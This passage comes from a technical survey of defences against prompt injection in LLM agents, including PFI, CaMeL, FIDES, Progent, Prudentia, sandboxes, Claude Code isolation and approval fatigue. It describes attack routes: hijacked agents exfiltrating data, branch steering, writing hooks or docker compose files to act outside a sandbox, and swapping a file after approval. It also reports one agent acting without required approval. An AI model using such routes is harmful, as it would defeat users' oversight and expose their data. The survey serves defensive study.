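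A compromised application may also influence the hub. *ACE* (2025), which examines the security of such systems, describes the hub as adding each spoke's output to the prompt of a model that decides what happens next. An injection in that output could then reach a model that is supposed to be outside every compartment. An injection could also affect later requests through the hub's memory, which records the user's exchanges with every spoke, has a language model summarise them, and supplies the summaries to the planner.

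### Checking what crosses the boundary

In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) draw the boundary between trusted and untrusted data instead of between applications. Their system, PFI, has a trusted agent with all the user's permissions and an untrusted agent with few or none. As in Willison's design, the trusted agent refers to untrusted data only by identifiers, such as #DATA0, and has the untrusted agent read it.

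Unlike Willison's quarantined model, PFI's untrusted agent may use some tools if the developer allows it. PFI controls this through access tokens, the keys that services such as Google Drive already use to limit what a program may do. For example, the untrusted agent's token might allow web searches and cover one shared folder, while the trusted agent's token covers the whole drive.

False or malicious data can still do harm. Suppose the user asks for a news summary to be emailed to Alice, and one article contains a phishing link. The trusted agent could send Alice the link without reading it. PFI therefore alerts the user whenever untrusted data appears in the final answer or enters a tool call that the untrusted agent could not make itself.

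PFI has a separate check for requests that require the agent to act on what it reads. For example, if the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, the trusted agent has to see the instructions. PFI shows the user the text and its source, and passes the text on only if the user trusts it. The value of this endorsement depends on whether the user can recognise a malicious installation command.

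In the budget errand, PFI could treat the emails from colleagues and from Mallory as f-secure does. Unlike f-secure, it could pass an outside contractor's email to the trusted agent after showing the user the relevant text. The agent could then use the contractor's figure, but the user would have to notice any instruction in the text to send the budgets elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on a modified version of AgentDojo, with added attacks that supply false information or phishing links. They also tested an agent that asks for approval before every tool call, and their own reconstruction of IsolateGPT:

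| System | Alerts per task | Tasks successfully attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 81.4% |
| IsolateGPT, reconstructed | 0.04 | 72.2% |
| PFI | 1.49 | 0% |
| Approval before every call | 4.11 | 0% |

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the system alerted the user, so requiring approval before every call also gives a 0% attack success rate. PFI achieved the same rate with about a third as many alerts. The comparison is harsh on IsolateGPT because many of the attacks stayed within one application or used false data, and IsolateGPT was not designed to stop those.

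PFI completed 61.9% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 81.4% for the undefended agent. Kim and colleagues examined failures across all the models tested and found that about three-quarters came from models mishandling the untrusted data, often by using identifiers incorrectly. The average AgentDojo task took 8.9 seconds instead of 5.5 and cost almost twice as much.

Kim and colleagues report that PFI raised no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action. An alert about a harmless news summary therefore counts as correct. Users can reduce alerts by choosing to always trust a source. PFI stores that choice for future runs, so an attacker who later gains control of the source can send data that PFI treats as trusted.

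### What an operating-system sandbox restricts

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a program can read or change, which other processes it can affect, and which network addresses it can reach. These limits apply regardless of what the model has read or why it runs a command. IsolateGPT uses operating-system restrictions to keep its spokes apart, but a sandbox on its own does not separate Mallory's text from the user's request inside the model.

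A sandbox would therefore do little to protect the budget errand. The agent has to reach the mail service to notify the manager, and an email to Mallory goes through the same service. A sandbox is more useful for a coding agent, which runs arbitrary commands on a computer full of files that most tasks don't need.

Anthropic argues that such an agent needs limits on both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys. Without file limits, it could alter system files to escape the sandbox and then gain network access. A sandbox can also reduce approval requests, because the agent can run commands freely inside it. One reason Anthropic gives for using a sandbox is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they are asked.

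### How Claude Code is isolated

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, the text commands that run programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands can write only to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. If a command tries to reach a new web domain, Claude Code asks the user or, in its automatic mode, has a classifier review the command.

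The sandbox doesn't cover the agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. It also doesn't cover MCP servers, which are programs that supply extra tools, or *hooks*, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. Both run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, unless the user has switched this option off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

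Exceptions to the sandbox can create further gaps. A user might let `docker compose`, which starts groups of programs, run outside the sandbox because it doesn't work inside. It takes its instructions from a file in the working directory, and the agent can edit that file. A hijacked agent could therefore write instructions into the file and have the tool carry them out with the user's full access.

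Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes stronger options that put the whole agent inside the boundary, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. These options differ in where the agent can write:

| Isolation | What it contains | Writable locations |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Working directory, temporary directory and any added directories |
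| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | Project directory, Claude Code's own configuration files and a temporary directory |
| Container | The whole development environment | Includes any folder from the user's computer that the user makes writable |

Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, in which the agent runs on a separate virtual machine. The user's GitHub token stays outside that machine, and a proxy gives the agent more limited credentials. An attacker therefore can't steal the token through an injection, but may still be able to misuse the access the limited credentials allow.

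A coding agent has to leave some files behind, since the changed code is usually what the user wanted. Files that other software will later treat as instructions are dangerous. In the project's main folder, the sandbox runtime blocks changes to several such files by default, including scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically and files that define Claude Code's commands and MCP servers. On Linux, it builds the list of blocked files only at launch, so the list does not cover the scripts in any code repository the agent downloads during the run.

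Claude Code also needs to write to its own configuration directory, which contains settings for future sessions. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session that can write to these settings could add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. It recommends blocking the settings files individually and reviewing every writable location after an unattended run. Otherwise, a web page could lead the agent to add a hook without breaking any sandbox limit, and the next launch would run that hook with the user's full access.

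## Do the limits hold against attackers who adapt?

An attacker who knows how a defence works can try to get past its limits, or can stay within them and do as much harm as they allow. Let S be the set of all sequences of actions that the defence permits in one run. The guarantee is that no injection can cause a sequence outside S. If it holds, the worst damage an attacker can do is

max harm(s), taken over all s in S

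A guarantee can therefore hold and still permit a disaster if S contains one. Benchmark results can hide this because researchers often discount attacks that stay inside S. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests of Progent, and Costa and colleagues did not count some successful attacks on FIDES because the policy permitted the action.

### What an injection can do within the limits

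Each approach leaves the attacker with different options:

| Approach | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Change the values that pass between planned steps, or influence which planned branch runs |
| Labelled data | Corrupt any untrusted text that the policy accepts, such as the body of an email |
| Written policy | Make any call that the rules allow |
| Separate compartments | Use any tool inside the compartment it has taken over |

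In the budget errand, Mallory could still influence any email summary that the agent sends to the manager, as well as any text it shows the user. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop a misleading summary or a message that persuades the user to do something unsafe. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers also treat such attacks as out of scope, and that the danger grows as people act on more text written by agents.

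An injection can also bias a choice among valid options, such as several hotels within the user's budget. Shi and colleagues exclude these attacks partly because an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could lie in it, and a human reader could not detect the lie either. This is a fair point about false facts, but it is weaker for commands, because a person who reads a review ordering them to book a certain hotel will probably ignore it, whereas a model may obey.

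Sometimes the attacker wants the harm that a defence still permits. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a banking agent written in its formal language, which attaches a label to every value. The agent ran under attack 1,296 times on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using three models. Only two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

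The agent has to endorse the file's contents to do this task. Without endorsement, the software blocks both the attack and honest payment requests that arrive in files. CaMeL's designers had found the same case in their own tests and placed it outside their threat model. Labels record where the payment details came from, and the user wanted the agent to take them from that file.

### Is the remaining harm smaller and easier to anticipate?

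Defenders can reply that these attacks are much weaker than an ordinary prompt injection, which can use any of the agent's tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* makes this argument for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It adapts CaMeL so that the planner writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before a quarantined model looks at the screen. An attacker can't add an action to the plan, but can use false information on the screen to deceive the quarantined model and send the agent down the wrong branch, which the paper calls *branch steering*.

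They argue that branch steering is harder when the attacker wants something specific. One deception may be enough to misuse a routine step that appears in many plans, such as dismissing a cookie notice. Redirecting a bank transfer would require several deceptions that fit the plan for that task. A person or a program can also inspect the plan before it runs, which is impossible when an agent chooses each step as it goes.

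A reviewer can realistically inspect short plans. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, so a reviewer could list most of the possible outcomes. The plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. Forty yes-or-no branches give 41 paths if each is nested inside another, but about a trillion if they run one after another. A reviewer could still check which actions appear in such a plan, but could hardly check every combination of branches.

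Policies are also harder to write for these agents. Software can check the recipient of an email, but it can't judge a click at a certain point on the screen unless it knows what is there. The researchers therefore left out the policies of CaMeL and FIDES and added two other checks. One compared the quarantined model's answer with the web page's underlying code, and the other used another model to confirm the answer.

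They then tested two attacks, one to lead the agent to a malicious website and one to make it click on an advertisement. Both succeeded against the added checks, although the check of the page's code stopped the first attack on one type of advertisement. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. The tests assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan, which is a difficult case for the defence. They do not measure how often such attacks would succeed on ordinary websites.

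Limiting the number of actions does not necessarily keep the remaining harm small. In the banking example, one corrupted value was enough to send money to the attacker. A better guide to that harm is the most dangerous action in S and how much of it the attacker can control.

S can also be larger than it looks. When the LLMbda researchers reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off, two attacks succeeded that a fixed plan would normally stop. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that could carry out many different instructions from the file. The program was fixed, but the file's author could choose which of its tools to use. With the policies switched on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished.

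The rerun also helps explain why systems of this kind get such low attack success rates on AgentDojo. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task. A fixed plan stops most of those attacks without any labels. The other 47 pairs are a better test of whether labels and policies work, because the planned actions could be enough to carry out the attack.

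### Two adaptive tests of Progent

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. Such attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, many of which had done well on fixed benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly used fixed benchmarks to test defences that sit outside the model. These defences may be harder to break, because an attacker can't make ordinary code ignore a rule by injecting a prompt. But Progent uses a language model to update its rules during a run, and an attacker may be able to manipulate that model.

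Shi and colleagues tested this weakness themselves with three types of attack. In the first, they tried to make the updating model allow every tool, and in the second, the tools the attacker needed. For the third, they used AgentVigil, an automated system that searches for effective injections. As in Progent's main tests, software approved every proposed expansion of the policy.

Shi and colleagues report that these attacks raised the success rate only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues give success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The highest is well above the 1.0% in Progent's main AgentDojo test, but far below the 39.9% for an agent with no defence. The result is encouraging because automatic approval had disabled monotonic confinement, so an attacker who fooled the updating model could have gained new permissions.

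In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test of Progent. They tested no other defence. Both the agent and the model that wrote the policies were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o. The test covered three of AgentDojo's four settings, with the first eight user tasks in each and all of the attacks for that setting. The adaptive attack aimed to make the updating model allow the attacker's tool call. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the whole experiment three times and averaged the attack success rates:

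| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average, but only because of the Slack results. In banking, it succeeded nearly twice as often. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss this difference as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 percentage points it exceeds the standard deviation of either rate (0.7 and 1.3 points). Both rates are low, and it is impossible to tell from only three repetitions whether the difference is real.

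The workspace results don't show whether Progent stops attacks, because the standard attack also failed there without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues examined one of these runs and found that the injection had reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question.

The fall in Slack may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to fool the updating model also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run the adaptive attack against an agent with no defence, which could have tested this explanation. They also did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, or attacks that use only tools the policy already allows. The second kind would not need to fool the updating model.

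Narisetty and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they have not been peer reviewed. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools based on this approach. Together, the two tests are modest evidence that attackers can't easily exploit Progent's updating model. There is much less evidence about how well other defences outside the model would work against a determined attacker.

### What a proof leaves out

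A mathematical proof covers every attack within its model of the system, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But it does not show that the real system matches the model, so an adaptive attacker can look for one of the model's assumptions that is false in practice.

One assumption is that the labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that labelling systems generally trust whatever the user types. If an attacker persuades the user to paste in malicious text, the system will label that text as trusted, and every later step will apply the rules correctly to a wrong label. They add that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

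A proof also doesn't show that the first policy is strict enough, so someone still has to check that. Progent's monotonic confinement, for example, limits changes to the policy, so it would hold even if the first policy allowed the agent to do anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request can produce a policy with more permissions than the task needs, and that users can approve expansions they should refuse.

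The third common assumption is that every relevant action passes through the check. Calls to tools built into an agent bypass Progent's proxy, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover hooks. Label tracking can have similar gaps inside a single program. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two in CaMeL that could leak secrets. CaMeL's interpreter tracks only the branch that a program takes, so a secret can affect a variable without changing the variable's label. The software that restarts a failed program runs outside the interpreter, and nothing tracks what each failure reveals. One failure may reveal a single bit, but repeated restarts could reveal the whole secret.

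The LLMbda researchers also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound for every program its planner might write. The researchers wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved noninterference for the software that runs the agent.

That removes this type of error, but the theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, and it does not guarantee that an endorsement is wise. The two successful attacks on the banking agent went through an endorsed file and were consistent with the proof.

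A guarantee may also be lost when someone adapts a defence to a different kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, tests versions of Progent and CaMeL modified to check shell commands, using five models and 200 combinations of attack and task for each model and defence. In nine of the ten comparisons, the uncertainty ranges for the defended and undefended agents overlapped, so the defences produced no clear benefit. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. This is sensible because the modified CaMeL kept a policy derived from the user's request but lacked the full system's interpreter and quarantined model, on which its protection depends.

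### Permitted steps that add up to an attack

Many policies check one call at a time. Suppose a rule allows payments of up to $100 to one supplier. An injection that causes 50 payments of $99 costs the user $4,950, although every payment obeys the rule. A limit on the total would stop this, but the software would have to remember earlier payments.

Labels provide some of this memory, because a secret keeps its label when the agent copies it from one step to the next. They do not count payments or record whether the agent has asked for approval. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL has no direct way to state a rule about a whole run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, can check such rules in advance. Even such a rule would miss an attack spread over several runs unless the software kept its records between runs.

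In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) tested how much remembering earlier steps helps. They wrote 12 attack sequences and 12 legitimate ones for coding agents, each with five steps, and compared three methods.

The first method was an idealised Conseca-style policy. It allowed the tools, programs, folders and websites that the legitimate tasks needed, and checked each call without considering earlier ones. The second used a single taint flag. Once an agent had read outside text or a sensitive file, the software blocked all later calls that could change something, including calls to run the project's tests.

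The third method was the researchers' own system, ActiveSecHarness. It gives every file and agent one label for trust and another for sensitivity. If agent B reads file f, the agent's new label is the join of both labels:

ℓ(B) ← ℓ(B) ⊔ ℓ(f)

If one agent writes a secret to a file and another agent reads it, the second agent's label becomes sensitive and the software stops it from sending data over the network. The results were:

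| Method | Attack sequences blocked | Legitimate sequences blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step policy | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Single taint flag | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ActiveSecHarness | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The step-by-step policy missed four attacks, which Hegelich and colleagues explain partly by how steps combine and partly by what files contain. Two of the attacks depended on a combination of steps. In one, the agent read a malicious bug report and then ran a permitted program for the attacker. In the other, two agents passed a secret through a shared file and sent it to a permitted website. The remaining two attacks each depended on the contents of a single file, one an archive and the other a disguised program. A policy that inspected the files could have stopped both without remembering earlier steps.

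The evidence that memory matters therefore comes from two sequences. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks the policy blocked runs from 35% to 90%. The policy was a simplified stand-in for Conseca, so the figures do not show how Conseca or Progent would perform.

Hegelich and colleagues scripted every tool call, with no live agent and no attacker who adapted to the defences. They also designed the system that did best. In a separate test of single calls, that system at first blocked 124 of 132 attacks. It blocked all 132 only after they added five rules to cover gaps the test had exposed. An adaptive attacker would look for gaps that the test did not include.

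ActiveSecHarness also relaxes a label to avoid blocking legitimate work. After an agent summarises an outside bug report, the system gives the summary a more trusted label than the report, so the agent can edit files and run isolated tests. Under f-secure's rule, the summary would stay untrusted. A malicious instruction that survived in the summary could lead the agent to damage the project's code using only permitted edits.

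## What the limits cost in completed tasks and human approvals

An agent is useful because it can act on what it reads, and these defences restrict that ability. Suppose a user tells the agent to do what Alice asks in her email. Alice might want an invoice paid or a meeting moved, and the user delegated the task partly to avoid having to find out which.

A planner that fixes every step in advance can plan to open the email, but it can't plan the payment because it doesn't yet know that one is needed. With labels, the planner can read the email and continue if the user's settings list Alice as trusted. If she is an outside contractor, the planner sees only a variable name. FIDES would let it open the variable, but the conversation would then become untrusted and the policy would block the payment. Progent's first policy would allow little more than finding the email, so somebody would have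 to approve an expansion of the policy to allow the payment.

In each case, the software lacks information about how much authority the user meant to give Alice. The user surely gave her some by naming her email in the request, but that authority may not cover a $5,000 payment or an errand that someone else pasted into her message.

### AgentDyn's open-ended tasks

Only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). (Costa and colleagues' figure for data-dependent tasks is much higher, probably because it includes tasks that a program with a branch could handle.) In the DRIFT paper, Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on six tasks that require such changes, and it completed none. Because these tasks are rare in AgentDojo, a defence can score well on it by holding the agent to its first plan.

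AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, 20 each for shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. In every task, the agent must replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average and the agent has about 33 tools to choose from, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 attack cases. Injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in a web page's advertising banner.

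The results for two of the models were:

| Defence | GPT-4o, tasks completed | GPT-4o, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The completion figures are for runs without attacks. The order was the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 60.0% of tasks without a defence, 33.3% with DRIFT, 13.3% with Progent and none with CaMeL.

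CaMeL's zeros follow almost directly from the benchmark's requirement to replan, which a fixed plan does not allow. They don't measure how many of a real user's requests require replanning. Progent can change its policy, so its losses have a different cause. Li, Wen and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost everything useful. Some of this may be due to the model rather than the method, because Progent completed nearly four times as many tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as with GPT-4o.

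Newer models have replaced all of these. Li, Wen and colleagues chose the older models for their main comparison because developers have probably trained newer ones to resist the standard attack wording used in it. Three members of the team, including its lead author, also built DRIFT, which did best of the three defences. Even with DRIFT, the models completed between a quarter and a half fewer tasks than they did undefended.

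Detectors had the same trouble. With ProtectAI's detector, GPT-4o completed no tasks because the detector couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained by Meta to resist injections, best balanced completing tasks with blocking attacks. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks succeeded. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that such training may be more practical than limits outside the model. But their attack used one fixed template, so the 9.0% is little evidence of how well the model would resist attackers who adapt.

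The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example before requesting a one-time passcode by email. The researchers told them to finish every task without asking. This instruction makes runs comparable, but it also removes the obvious way to find out how much authority Alice has.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is biased against the limits. Researchers give the defended agent no human help and count every blocked call as a failure, while the undefended agent acts as if a person had approved everything. Real products ask users to approve some calls. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. An agent that tracks labels could skip many of those requests, because it has to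 ask only when a call breaks the policy.

The researchers, most of them from Microsoft and several of them among the developers of FIDES, describe autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without human approval. In practice, they count approvals. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, and v(τᵢ) the number of calls in it that break the policy and so need approval. With n tasks, the completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

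TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

The second measure is the sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks. In the budget errand, an agent that asks before sending each email needs one approval to warn the manager. An agent that has read only trusted emails needs none, so its run counts towards TCR@0.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given each tool's policy in the tool's description. The planner also tracks the trust level of its own conversation. Before opening an untrusted variable, it must write down why it needs the contents and which calls it is likely to make afterwards.

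The planner can then open the variable without asking, which taints the conversation, or ask the user to endorse the text. If the email contains ten errands that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. If the user only wants a summary of some appointments, the planner can read them without asking, because no consequential call will follow.

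Endorsement addresses the problem of Alice's email most directly, but it concentrates the risk in a single approval. If Mallory has slipped an eleventh errand into the text and the user misses it, that errand gains the same authority as Alice's. Ten separate requests would have given the user a second chance to notice it.

### Fewer approvals on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo, five times each, with no attacks. With GPT-5, the averages were:

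| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one per task | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| One label for the conversation | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the first agent did with unlimited approvals. This is strong evidence that limits can reduce human effort as well as add to it, at least on tasks like AgentDojo's.

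The advantage depends on the model, however. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of the tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed three times as many approvals in total. Planning around a policy seems to need a model that reasons well. The approval totals leave out failed tasks. In most of those, the agent kept trying calls that the policy blocked, so a real user would have been asked to approve at least some of them before giving up.

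Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 3.9 cents, compared with 0.4 cents for the agent with a single label, and took about twice as many turns. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost and expect it could fall considerably.

Their second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The researchers labelled posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. Across four models, 14.6% to 61.1% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, and it would have needed an average of one to four approvals per task. Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the injections no longer distracted the planner.

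Those zeros are weak evidence because WASP has only two legitimate tasks, upvoting a post and commenting on one. The agent can do both without reading any untrusted text, so neither tests the objection. Some AgentDojo tasks do test it, and Prudentia cut approvals on the data-dependent ones by up to 2.5 times. AgentDyn's longer tasks would be a harder test.

### What a sandbox adds to a policy

Written policies and sandboxes can also block legitimate work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes each action, a gate checks it against 17 rules, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the log. The tests assume the attacker already controls the agent. They include 54 legitimate operations and 117 attacks that disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a protected file's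 path in an unusual way.

| Controls | Disguised attacks allowed | Legitimate operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that check the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox provides much of the protection and causes all the wrongful refusals. These refusals happen because the gate permits writing to some places that the sandbox blocks. An organisation could probably avoid some of them by making the two layers' write permissions match.

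The sandbox row comes from a simulation, which at first refused 20.4% of the legitimate operations. Jing found that nearly half of those refusals were errors in the simulation and corrected the figure. When the real sandbox ran 66 of the attacks, 7.6% had an effect, but they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted. A direct comparison is more convincing, because turning the real sandbox off let through 45 of 88 attacks that it had stopped. All these figures should be treated with caution, since Jing is an independent researcher who wrote both the system and the tests, and the paper has not yet passed peer review.

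The experiment also exposed a weakness in approvals. In an early version, an attacker could replace a file after the gate had approved it, and this attack deleted a decoy file in two of seven tests. The final version ties each approval to the exact contents of the file and lets the executor use that approval only once.

Jing also replaced the gate with a prompt telling Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval before doing anything dangerous. The models let through between 89.8% and 100% of a sample of the disguised attacks. These figures include attacks that led to a request for approval, on the assumption that nobody is there to refuse, so an attentive user would have stopped some of them.

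### Approval fatigue

Most of these designs leave some decisions to a person, and their results are often based on the assumption that the person decides well. Approval fatigue makes that doubtful. The problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which few phone users paid attention to permission screens or understood them, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar.

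*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not include enough information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often approvals work.

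Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported the same habit. They clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness rather than trust, which is a problem for any system that learns permissions from a user's past choices. The participants' accounts don't measure how quickly attention falls. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) still leaves to future research the hypothesis that developers review less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

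Products try to reduce the burden of approvals, usually by giving up some security. A user who chooses "always allow" answers fewer questions, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this choice silently widens what the agent may do. Approving everything inside a sandbox is safer, but only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

This strengthens the case for counting approvals. If a user gets seven approval requests from Prudentia instead of fifty from another agent, they can give each one more attention. Some approvals are still needed, though. Kolluri and colleagues note that tracking labels protects against injections but not against a model that misunderstands the task, and a person may still need to catch those mistakes.

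### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can get some protection without labels on every value or a new policy for each request. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule that looks only at what an agent can do within one session. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

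An agent should have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The reasoning is that the worst attacks need all three, because Mallory has to get her text in, reach the budgets and send them out.

The budget agent has all three properties. A developer could remove A by letting it read only colleagues' emails, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients. Removing B would defeat the agent's purpose, but Meta suggests it for a web research assistant, which can browse freely in a sandbox without the user's private data. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

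The rule takes little effort to apply because a developer can do it on paper before building anything. But Meta acknowledges that it does not prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's reply. It also does not help when an email from an unknown sender asks for a payment from the user's account. That task needs all three properties, so a person has to approve the payment and may do so without checking it.

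### What has reached products

Developers publish little about how their agents enforce limits, so the best evidence comes from outside researchers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed systems, including f-secure, Progent, DRIFT and Prudentia, with five products from Anthropic and OpenAI that the researchers tried in May and June 2026. The products had almost no formal policies, and when ordinary code enforced limits, it mostly did so by asking the user for approval.

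ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave users no way to set permissions and opened Gmail without asking. Between these two, a language model often decided whether an action could go ahead without the user's approval. Claude once created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set it to "Needs approval". In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model reviews actions only if the user turns this on, and the review then covers every tool in the session.

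The products did better than most of the research systems at letting users alter or revoke a permission later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow. Michael and Roesner could not see inside the products, so the products might use labels or fixed plans that they did not detect, and the products may have changed since the study.

The developers' own documents also show simple policies and isolation in use, mostly as settings that customers have to choose well. Anthropic's documents describe permission rules, a classifier that reviews actions in automatic mode, and the sandboxes for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a customer's security team responsible for verifying whom an agent acts for and for keeping its tasks within permitted bounds.

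There is much less public evidence that fixed plans and label tracking are deployed. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. But approving a plan doesn't by itself stop later text from changing what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a deployed version of FIDES, which would be the main exception.

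## What happens when memory and files outlast the run

Many agents now remember things between runs, so a user can ask for "the usual" budget notice without listing the recipients again. The defences described so far limit what an agent does within a single run, from the user's request to the final step. During that run, the agent may save notes, change files or store a permission for later runs to use. This *persistent state* can make a sequence of runs unsafe even when each run is safe on its own.

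Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, trace the problem to the assumption that an agent forgets everything when a task ends. If it did, a designer would only have to show that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls. These checks are not enough once something the agent saved earlier can steer, or even authorise, its next action. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve state than to how to correct or remove it.

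Persistent state includes much more than memory entries:

| Kind of state | Example in the budget agent | Possible effect on a later run |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, preferences and summaries | A note about who receives budget notices | Supplies the recipients |
| Skills | A saved procedure for sending notices | Repeats steps in a situation they no longer fit |
| Task lists and triggers | A reminder to send a notice every month | Starts a run without a new request |
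| Permissions and credentials | An "always allow" choice for sending email | Lets a call through without approval |
| Shared stores | A folder that other agents also read | Carries content into other users' runs |
| Outside effects | A calendar entry or a sent email | Comes back later as ordinary data |

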